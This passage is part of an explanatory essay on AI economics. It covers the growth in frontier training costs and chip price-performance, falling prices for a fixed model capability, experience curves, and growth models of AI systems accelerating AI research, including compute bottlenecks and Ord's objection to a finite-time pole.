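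He reports that the other measures follow straight lines and show no acceleration. However, he took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, which is also how training compute has grown since AlexNet.

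## What AI compute and AI capability cost

The amount of text a dollar buys is only one measure of AI prices, and these prices do not all move the same way. Developers pay more every year to train a frontier model, while the price of an operation falls by about a third a year. The price of a fixed capability falls faster, though estimates range from less than 2× to 900× a year. The longest of these series covers eight years and the one for operations only three, so they are too short to show much about the long-run shape of growth. They are more useful for working out how much of the growth in training compute came from better chips and how much from bigger budgets.

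### What a frontier training run costs

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run. The chips also outlast the run, so anyone estimating its cost must decide how much of their price to include. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the value that chips lose during a run as the run's chip cost.

They start from the price of a chip when it first went on sale, then multiply by about 1.6 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network that links the servers. Newer chips make old ones less valuable, so they let that value fall by 0.14 orders of magnitude (28 per cent) a year, the rate at which graphics chips were improving per dollar. The charge is then

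cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours/8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32, so using a chip for a full year of training adds about a third of the chip's value to the cost of the run. Electricity is an additional cost.

An Nvidia A100, for example, sold for $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,600 with its share of the server and network. By the formula, the $30,600 falls to $18,900 after a year and a half, and an hour's use then costs 70 cents. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 1.16 million A100-hours to train, which comes to about $810,000 before electricity. If the final training run's share of the project's budget matched its share of the energy, the run actually cost about $1.2 million. At cloud rental prices, it would have cost $2 million.

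Cottier and colleagues applied this method to 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest at its release. The cost grew 2.4× a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5× a year. The growth rate is much more certain than any single cost estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of three or four. The estimates for Google's models are the least certain, because Google did not sell its TPU chips and Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their value. Without those models, the growth rate rises to about 3× a year.

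The most expensive training run in Cottier and colleagues' data was GPT-4's, at $40 million. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. Neither figure includes researchers' pay and equity, which made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total for the four models whose full development cost they estimated.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year, without giving a period or a range. Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, allows a rough test of the 2.4× and 3.5× rates. Its 5 × 10^26 operations would take about 420 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at a third of peak speed. For two-year-old chips bought at $30,000 each, the formula gives a cost of about $490 million. Starting from GPT-4, costs would have reached $310 million by then at 2.4× a year and $740 million at 3.5×. The Grok 4 estimate implies growth of about 2.9× a year, but it is too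 uncertain to rule out either rate.

### What a dollar buys in operations

For the price of an operation, Epoch AI divides the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance of chip i × units sold) / Σ(price of chip i × units sold)

Performance here means peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score for both, which avoids the false jumps that a change of precision can cause. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) takes the older approach of plotting individual graphics chips at 32-bit precision. That also keeps the task constant, but modern AI training mostly uses shorter numbers, and a chart of chips on sale doesn't show which ones people bought.

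Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew by a factor of 1.49 a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a factor of 1.40. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its next generation, Blackwell.

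A hyperbola fitted to those twelve quarters would probably show a strong acceleration caused by a single change of product. Growth looks much steadier over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and does about 200 times the work, so it is 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also 1.49× a year.

### Checking the growth rates against each other

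The cost of a training run is the number of operations times the price per operation, so growth in compute divided by growth in cost should equal growth in price-performance. Compute grows 5× a year and cost 3.5×, so price-performance should grow 5/3.5, or 1.43×, a year, close to the 1.49× in the chip sales.

This agreement is weak confirmation because the cost series is built from the other two. Estimates of training cost start from chip-hours and chip prices, and the chip-hours often come from dividing training compute by chip speed. The agreement therefore mainly shows that the calculations are consistent. The implied gain is also uncertain. Training compute may be growing anywhere from 4× to 6× a year, which would put the gain between 1.14× and 1.71×.

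The same check on the older figures shows a discrepancy. Frontier compute grew about 4.2× a year after 2018. Dividing that by the 2.4× annual growth in cost gives a 1.75× annual increase in compute per dollar, while Cottier and colleagues assume only 1.38× in their depreciation rate. Their rate is based on 32-bit arithmetic, but developers were switching to lower-precision numbers, which gave them more operations for the same money. That could account for most of the difference.

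Training compute has recently grown 5× a year and spending 3.5× a year, so on a logarithmic scale spending accounts for 78 per cent of the growth in compute. Better and cheaper chips account for the other 22 per cent. So even if knowledge about chips compounds, it explains only about a fifth of the growth.

### The price of reaching a fixed score

The main estimates of the price of a fixed capability cover what users pay to run a model, not what it costs to train one. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, describes each system by a function s(x), the score it reaches when someone spends x on it. The inverse of this function gives the spending needed to reach a chosen score. The price of that score on a given date is the lowest such spending among all the systems on sale. Researchers have to choose the score, the set of models and whether to count the price of a token (a word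 or piece of a word) or of the whole job.

Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several scores from April 2023 to March 2025. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token fell by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the score, with a median of 50×.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got falls of about 5× to 10× a year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price, which gives the cost of running the whole test, and fitted

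log(price) = a + b·log(score/(1 − score)) + c·t

where t is time in years and the price at a constant score changes by a factor of e^c each year. They give three reasons for their lower figure. The first is tokens. Newer "reasoning" models write long working notes before they answer, so a job can cost more even when each token is cheaper. Their data also start a year later, in April 2024, and so miss what may have been an unusually fast early stage. And they had nearly ten times as many models for each benchmark.

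The choice of score matters at least as much. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7×. A single average, such as a median of 50×, therefore depends heavily on which scores go into it.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asks a different question: how fast did prices fall across the whole market, as a statistical agency might measure it? Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability number θ for each model and joined these to a record of 21,024 listed prices. The index then comes from the regression

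log(price) = a + b·θ + d_t

in which d_t is the price level in month t for a model of constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used it for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average listed price went up by about 7 per cent a year. But the average model on sale became much more capable, and at the market's going rate for capability that gain was worth a fall of 0.58 a year in the logarithm of the price. The net result is −0.51, or a price cut of 40 per cent a year. An index that follows each model's own price would show a fall of only 7 per cent, because companies rarely cut the price of an old model. They bring out a better one at a similar price.

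The table puts the estimates on one scale. It also includes an OECD index that fell about 80 per cent in 22 months and a result from *The Plunging Price of Thought* (Emberson and Roodman, Epoch AI, September 2026). The paper tracks the cheapest way to finish a task across models, settings and token budgets.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | tokens, cheapest model at a given score | 2023 to March 2025 | 9× to 900×, median 50× |
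| Emberson and Roodman | tasks, cheapest route to a given level | since 2023 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | whole benchmark, record-setting models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
| OECD | whole market, several kinds of model | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4× |
| Zhu | tokens, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× (1.1× to 2.4×) |

Whether an estimate follows the cheapest model that reaches a score or averages over everything on sale matters more than whether it counts tokens or tasks. Counting tokens can't explain the whole spread, because Zhu also counts tokens and gets the slowest fall. The estimates also depend on the period measured. Two months in 2025 account for half of the total fall in Zhu's index, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026, so nobody could fit a growth curve to it with any confidence.

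Zhu also tried to price completed tasks. The first version of the paper, in August 2026, reported a result that Zhu withdrew in November. Two of the three ways of calculating the trend show a rise and one shows a fall, but none of the trends is statistically distinguishable from no change. The token counts come from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, so the calculation can't be used to test the 13× estimate. Whether the average price of completed work is falling is still unknown.

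Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3× and 18× a year. Harder tasks often need more steps, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, so a model that can do them produces longer output. Redwood Research argues that this doesn't show AI becoming more expensive than human labour. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks of a length at which they succeed half the time for roughly 3 per cent of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen.

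### Falling with time or falling with experience

Forecasters mostly use one of two rules for falling costs. The generalised form of Moore's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage every year:

c = C·e^(−mt)

where c is the cost of a unit, C is a constant and m is the rate of decline. The experience curve, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has no clock in it. Cost depends on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

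c = C·x^(−w)

Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2^(−w). The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. Wright's law is therefore a simple model of compounding information, with past production as a proxy for the stock of knowledge.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these rules and four others on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. For every year in every series they fitted each rule to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and recorded the errors. This produced 37,745 errors to compare. (One rule, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it.)

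Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. At long horizons the difference between them was borderline statistically significant. A rule based only on the current year's production, which would mean that costs fall because larger factories produce more cheaply and not because of learning, did slightly worse at short horizons. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules, so knowing the technology helps far more than picking the right rule. Even then the uncertainty is large. The forecast for home solar electricity in 2030 was 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a typical error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

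The two laws did about equally well because production usually grows exponentially, a regularity that Nagy and colleagues found in their data. Devendra Sahal had pointed out in 1979 that the laws become indistinguishable in that case. Suppose x = A·e^(gt), where A is a constant and g is the growth rate of cumulative production. Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

c = C·(x/A)^(−m/g)

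This is Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues compared the fitted w with m/g for all 62 technologies and found that the values were nearly equal. When production grows exponentially, a regression can't separate the effect of production on cost from the effect of time.

The two laws give different predictions only when growth in production speeds up or slows down. If it suddenly speeds up, costs should fall faster under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's. This happened in the United States during the Second World War, when the military ordered huge quantities for reasons unrelated to cost. According to research cited in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in cost. Nagy and colleagues also suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, because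 their earlier work on computing had found faster-than-exponential improvement.

### A learning rate for AI chips

Sahal's formula makes it easy to work out an experience curve for AI chips. If cumulative computing power grows 2.5× a year, as Epoch AI finds quarterly sales have done since 2024, and price-performance grows 1.49×, then

w = ln(1.49)/ln(2.5) ≈ 0.44

and each doubling of all the computing power ever sold goes with a cost fall of 1 − 2^(−0.44), or about 26 per cent. The interval for price-performance alone stretches this from 21 to 32 per cent. The growth of the cumulative total is another weak point, because quarterly sales grew about 6× in 2023. If the total grew 4× a year over the whole period, the fall per doubling would be only 18 per cent.

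The calculation divides one growth rate by another, so any two exponential series would produce a learning rate, even if they were unrelated. Causation could also run the other way, with cheaper computing leading people to buy more. William Nordhaus, whose computing index appeared earlier, has argued that this kind of data can't separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway.

The timing of the AI data also counts against a simple learning explanation. Sales of computing power grew fastest in 2023, when performance per dollar barely moved. Growth in sales then slowed to 2.5×, and performance per dollar began to double. Applying the formula to each period separately gives w of about 0.03 for the first and about 0.76 for the second. This doesn't refute the learning explanation, because learning might take a couple of years to reach a new chip design. But w changed 25-fold within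 three years, so it isn't much use for forecasting.

Even if the experience curve were entirely causal, it would not give explosive growth on its own. Suppose buyers spend a fixed sum every year. They can then buy computing power in proportion to 1/c, so

dx/dt ∝ x^w

In the growth equation, 1 + B equals w, so with w at 0.44, B is −0.56 and growth is slower than any exponential. Spending has to grow about 1.7× a year to keep computing power growing 2.5× a year. The result changes if demand responds to price. If a 1 per cent fall in price raises purchases by ε per cent, then B = w·ε − 1, and the solution has a pole once ε exceeds about 2.3. Demand could be that sensitive for a while, but the sensitivity can't be measured from chip prices while investors' expectations are also pushing up demand.

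### Records, profit margins and worn-out tests

Many of these estimates use only the cheapest or best model at each date. Gundlach and colleagues exclude from their main results any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, but they also ran the regression on all models, which shows how much this selection matters. The table gives the annual fall in price for GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics (AIME) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). Open models are those whose weights anybody can download.

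| Benchmark | Record-setting models | All models | Record-setting, open only | All open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 3.8× | 4.6× | 1.2× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 7.0× | 4.7× | 2.7× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 1.6× | too few | too few |

Gundlach and colleagues think the other models improve more slowly because their makers aim at other things, such as speed. That is plausible, but as with record-setting computers, the record can also improve just because there are more models. Zhu counts 14 models above a middling capability level in January 2025 and 268 in July 2026. If the prices of such models were scattered at random around a constant level, with a typical spread of a factor of 2.7, the cheapest of 268 would still cost only about a third as much as the cheapest of 14. Some of the new models exist because of real progress, so the correction for the growing number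 of models should be smaller than this, but it isn't zero.

Profit margins affect every price in this section. If a company's margin shrinks from 80 to 40 per cent of the price, the price falls to a third with no change in technology. Anybody with suitable chips can run an open model, which keeps its margin low, so Gundlach and colleagues treat these models as a better guide to technical progress. Prices for record-setting open models fell almost as fast as for the whole group on GPQA Diamond but much more slowly on AIME, which hints at shrinking margins, although the intervals overlap. After allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about 3× a year to better methods.

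The chip series has a related inconsistency. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's large margin, but values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers. This makes Google's TPU v6e look two and a half times as cost-effective as Nvidia's GB300. A shift in spending towards chips valued at manufacturing cost would therefore count as progress even if no chip improved. The effect is small so far, since excluding the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 by about 6 per cent.

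Researchers also stop using a benchmark once most models get nearly everything right, because the scores no longer distinguish the models. The price of a given score is therefore recorded only for the few years between the first model to reach it and the benchmark's retirement. The price probably falls fastest in those years, because the first model to reach a new score is usually one of the most expensive on the market.

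Old benchmark questions also leak into training data, making cheap models that have seen the answers look more capable than they are. Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that tie the capability scale together over time. Nine could be tested, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if newer models had seen the questions. Dropping the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it cut the estimated annual fall in log price by more than half, from 0.89 to 0.38, when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact.

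## AI research that speeds up AI research

AI prices fall partly because researchers find better methods, and AI systems now do some of that research. The knowledge production function applies directly to this loop, in which research raises algorithmic efficiency and more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In the old loop between people and ideas, which broke down in the twentieth century, better technology had to feed more inventors before they could contribute, whereas a company with better software only has to start more copies.

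### More researchers on the same chips

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and C the computing power that a company uses to run AI researchers. The economic models that Ord reviews assume that AI does all the research and that the total labour is

L = C·A

so software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the knowledge production function gives

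dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this is Roodman's equation with B = λ − β, so efficiency follows a hyperbola if λ is greater than β, and λ = β is the borderline. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 1 per cent to the research labour, which raises the growth rate by λ per cent. But it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which lowers the growth rate by β per cent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that can be made only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

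Researchers usually write the condition for accelerating growth as λ/β > 1, because the ratio is easier to estimate than either parameter. The ratio doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. A hyperbola with a current growth rate of g reaches its pole in 1/(g·B) years, where B = λ − β. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, so that g is 1.10, and λ/β is 1.2. The pole is nine years away if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, but 45 years away if λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1. Since λ is at most 1 in these models, the pole is at least about five and a half years away at this ratio and growth rate.

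Ord says this isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. A more practical problem is that L = C·A holds only if A measures the computing needed to run an AI researcher, while most published rates measure the computing needed to train a model to a given level. These two computing requirements may fall at different speeds.

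### Dividing one growth rate by another

Write R for research effort of every kind, human or artificial. The growth rate of efficiency is then g_A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

d(log g_A)/dt = λ·g_R − β·g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side is zero, so

λ/β = g_A/g_R

We can estimate only this ratio from steady growth. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.1 both fit the data perfectly. A sudden change in effort would distinguish them. If a laboratory doubled its research effort overnight, progress would immediately become 2^λ times as fast, or twice as fast in the first case and 7 per cent faster in the second.

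Cunningham and colleagues work through an example for AI, using a 2024 estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. They estimate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and computing for experiments has roughly tripled each year. They know little about the computing used to run AI researchers, which was probably small until recently, so they assume that total research effort triples each year. The result is ln 3/ln 3 = 1, which is on the borderline.

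They also list other published efficiency rates, some of which cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The table shows how much the answer depends on the choice of rate.

| Efficiency estimate | Growth per year | λ/β if effort triples each year | λ/β if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models (2025) | 1.5× | 0.37 | 0.58 |
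| Pretraining, frontier models (2025) | 2.5× | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| Pretraining (2024) | 3× | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All stages (2025) | 3.5× | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All stages (2026) | 10× | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The rates differ so much partly because nobody can observe efficiency directly. Researchers usually infer it from the improvement in capability that growth in compute does not explain, so any error in the compute figures carries over into the efficiency estimate. Those figures have become less certain since 2024. Researchers can instead pick a benchmark score and measure how much less compute newer models need to reach it, but the result then depends on the benchmark and the score.

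The gap between small and frontier models also makes it harder to predict what research could achieve on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If T is constant, better methods help only until A reaches T, and capability stops improving at T². Past efficiency gains came while training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If reality is anything like this case, those gains overstate what research could achieve without that growth. But researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have larger computers. If the computers had stopped growing, they might have looked for different methods.

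### Estimates from older fields

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known estimates of β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They assumed λ = 1 and measured how far research productivity (growth per unit of effort) had fallen as technology improved. The American estimate of λ/β, about 0.32, comes from their work.

Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a model that allows for random shocks. Their estimate of λ/β was similar, about 0.25, but λ itself was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.13). The data therefore give only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affected productivity. Effort and productivity both grew so steadily that their logarithms have a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 67 annual observations contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent ones.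 The effort series is also questionable, since Bloom and his colleagues calculated it by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. Anyone who has other reasons to believe that research drives productivity can still use the ratio.

Computer chess offers better data because its progress was less smooth. Erdil and colleagues tracked the open-source program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 and measured effort by the number of daily tests on its shared testing network. Efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and testing grew 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 2.4, which is above the threshold, but the full model gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is below it.

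The equation for d(log g_A)/dt explains how this can happen. In the full model, λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48, which implies that the growth rate of efficiency was falling by about 17 per cent a year. Simple division assumes a steady growth rate, so it attributes to rising effort some progress that came from easy early gains. It overstates λ/β when progress is slowing and understates it when progress is speeding up. For AI, the direction of the error is unclear, because the 3× and 10× estimates measure different things and can't be used to tell whether efficiency gains have sped up.

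Causation is also hard to establish, even for chess. People may put more effort into a program when it looks promising, in which case progress would lead to more research as well as result from it.

For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the total improvement, which covered four years in one case and a decade or more in the others. They combined this figure with deliberately vague prior assumptions and the number of people publishing on the subject.

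| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Simple division | Median estimate of λ/β | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

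All four medians are above 1, which is much more favourable to explosive growth than the figure for the American economy. But only one interval excludes values below 1, and that estimate is based on the weakest data. The two-year doubling time for logic solvers comes from combining Moore's law with a remark that software had contributed at least as much as hardware. Each field has only one observation, so nobody can check whether the model fits. The chess result suggests that better data could easily move some of these estimates below 1.

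### When experiments are the scarce input

Even if λ is greater than β, more AI researchers might not help much if they have to wait for computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of labour and computing for experiments. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which laboratories raise the ratio of computing to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing.

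| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth with fixed computing |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)·λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing in research |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is below 1, the supply of experiments caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Growth can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

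One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. Regressing computing per employee on the ratio of pay to computing prices gives σ = 2.58, so an explosion would be possible.

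Raw compute may be the wrong measure, though, because testing an idea for a large model often takes an experiment of nearly the same size, and the models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. This gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

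The assumption behind the second version is plausible, but the data can hardly test it. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. A fixed ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. And because research computing is always set to a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the second regression, which probably explains much of its close fit (an R² of 0.98).

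The two estimates therefore don't settle whether experiments would hold back an explosion. Laboratories could test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this test and, as a cheaper substitute, a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

### Automating research task by task

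L = C·A also implies that enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's alternative, research requires many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Progress can increase the share of tasks that AI can do (capability) or the output per chip on those tasks (efficiency).

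Growth accelerates on fixed hardware only if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = λ·η/β

capability returns = λ·μ/((1 − ρ)·β)

A 1 per cent improvement in AI technology raises output per chip (efficiency) by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do (capability) by μ per cent. ρ, which is below 1, measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit growth, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks. Humans always keep some tasks in this model, but growth can still explode if the share of tasks they keep shrinks fast enough.

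Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) from the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that draw each input at random from its plausible range, growth explodes in 49 per cent of cases, a figure that reflects the lack of data more than the likely outcome. Growth explodes in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model also covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, so 49 per cent is too high if experiments are the real constraint.

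### Ord's objection to the pole

All these conditions come from equations with fixed powers, in which any superexponential growth in A reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord argues that this makes a pole look easier to reach than it is. His integral test shows that some superexponential growth, such as a double exponential, has no pole. He concedes that few equations fall between exponentials and poles, and would consider this gap a fairly minor point if AI improved continuously.

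But AI improves in rounds of design and training. If T_n is the length of round n, which Ord calls the generation time, and ΔA_n is the gain from that round, a pole requires two things:

- the total time T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite
- the total gain ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

A pole requires both that the rounds take a finite total time and that A grows without bound. If round n takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no pole even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Shortening round n to 1/n^1.01 years makes the total finite, and there is then a pole even if each round adds only 1/n to A.

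Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years, entirely because each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Real rounds probably can't shrink towards zero. Ord estimates that replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades and improving pretraining takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model can take seconds, but that software contributes so little to AI's capabilities that the gains would soon run out. If rounds approach a minimum length and each one improves A by a fixed percentage, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a very fast exponential, until A approaches some ceiling.

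The most obvious reply for defenders of the power-law model is that they don't need a pole. The conditions given by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues both concern whether growth accelerates on its own, and Ord himself accepts that a hyperbola may be a good model over many orders of magnitude before it fails.

They can also reply that fixed rounds may delay an explosion without making it much milder. The next table shows a system with B = 1 that starts at 1. Under continuous growth, it doubles in the first year and reaches its pole after two years. The other columns apply the same rule in rounds of fixed length.

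| Month | Continuous | One-month rounds | Six-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 24 | infinite | 11 | 3.7 |
| 30 | – | 88,000 | 7.0 |
| 48 | – | astronomically large | 3,200 |

With one-month rounds, the system does not reach infinity in finite time, but it passes 300 million in month 31. It would reach any physical limit only a few months later than the hyperbola would. With six-month rounds, the delay is substantial.

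However, the columns with rounds grow this fast only because each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. In the one-month case, A rises 61-fold between months 29 and 30. A month of training and testing seems unlikely to produce such a jump, and Ord finds a fixed percentage per round quite plausible. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a single round can achieve as more AIs do the research. Past data contain little evidence on this, because humans have done nearly all the work so far.

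Ord doesn't find the absence of a pole reassuring in itself, because if AI made research only ten times as fast, the world would still get a decade of progress every year. A pole in the data also wouldn't always be dramatic. One popular measure, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, could become infinite just because the system stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, even if it remained poor at others.

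### How strong the loop is in 2026

AI systems do not yet do all the research, so research effort does not rise one for one with efficiency as it does in L = C·A. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying three numbers:

(λ/β) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a rise of about 15 points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that better methods raise the index in the same way as more compute. With λ/β at 1, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

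They estimate the actual effect by comparing two Claude models from Anthropic. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, the gain is 9 per cent per point. The three numbers multiply to about 0.56, so the loop does not sustain itself.

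The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and labour is only one input to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. The fourfold figure also comes from people using a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16-point gap may not be quite right.

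But the recent effect could be larger than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, each of those points would have raised effort by about 15 per cent, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing. They report that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, although lines of code are a poor measure of research.

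The conclusion also depends on how fast efficiency grows. At 2.5× a year, the threshold rises from 15 to 18 per cent per point. At 10× a year, it falls to about 7 per cent, and even a 9 per cent effect would be enough for a self-sustaining loop. If research effort triples each year, the loop becomes self-sustaining when efficiency grows about 7× a year, which is well within the range of published estimates. The finding that the loop is too weak therefore depends as much on the 2024 efficiency estimate as on what engineers have reported since.

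Research effort may now be more than tripling each year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI has become much more useful for research, but faster growth in effort also lowers λ/β for any given rate of progress. If effort grows more than about 3.7× a year, even the 10× efficiency rate is too slow to make the loop self-sustaining at 9 per cent per point.

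A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. If computing is fixed and other research effort grows steadily, a loop strength of 0.56 would eventually make efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback (1/(1 − 0.56)). If computing also grows because more capable AI earns more money, this adds further loops. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that includes these loops but have not yet estimated it.

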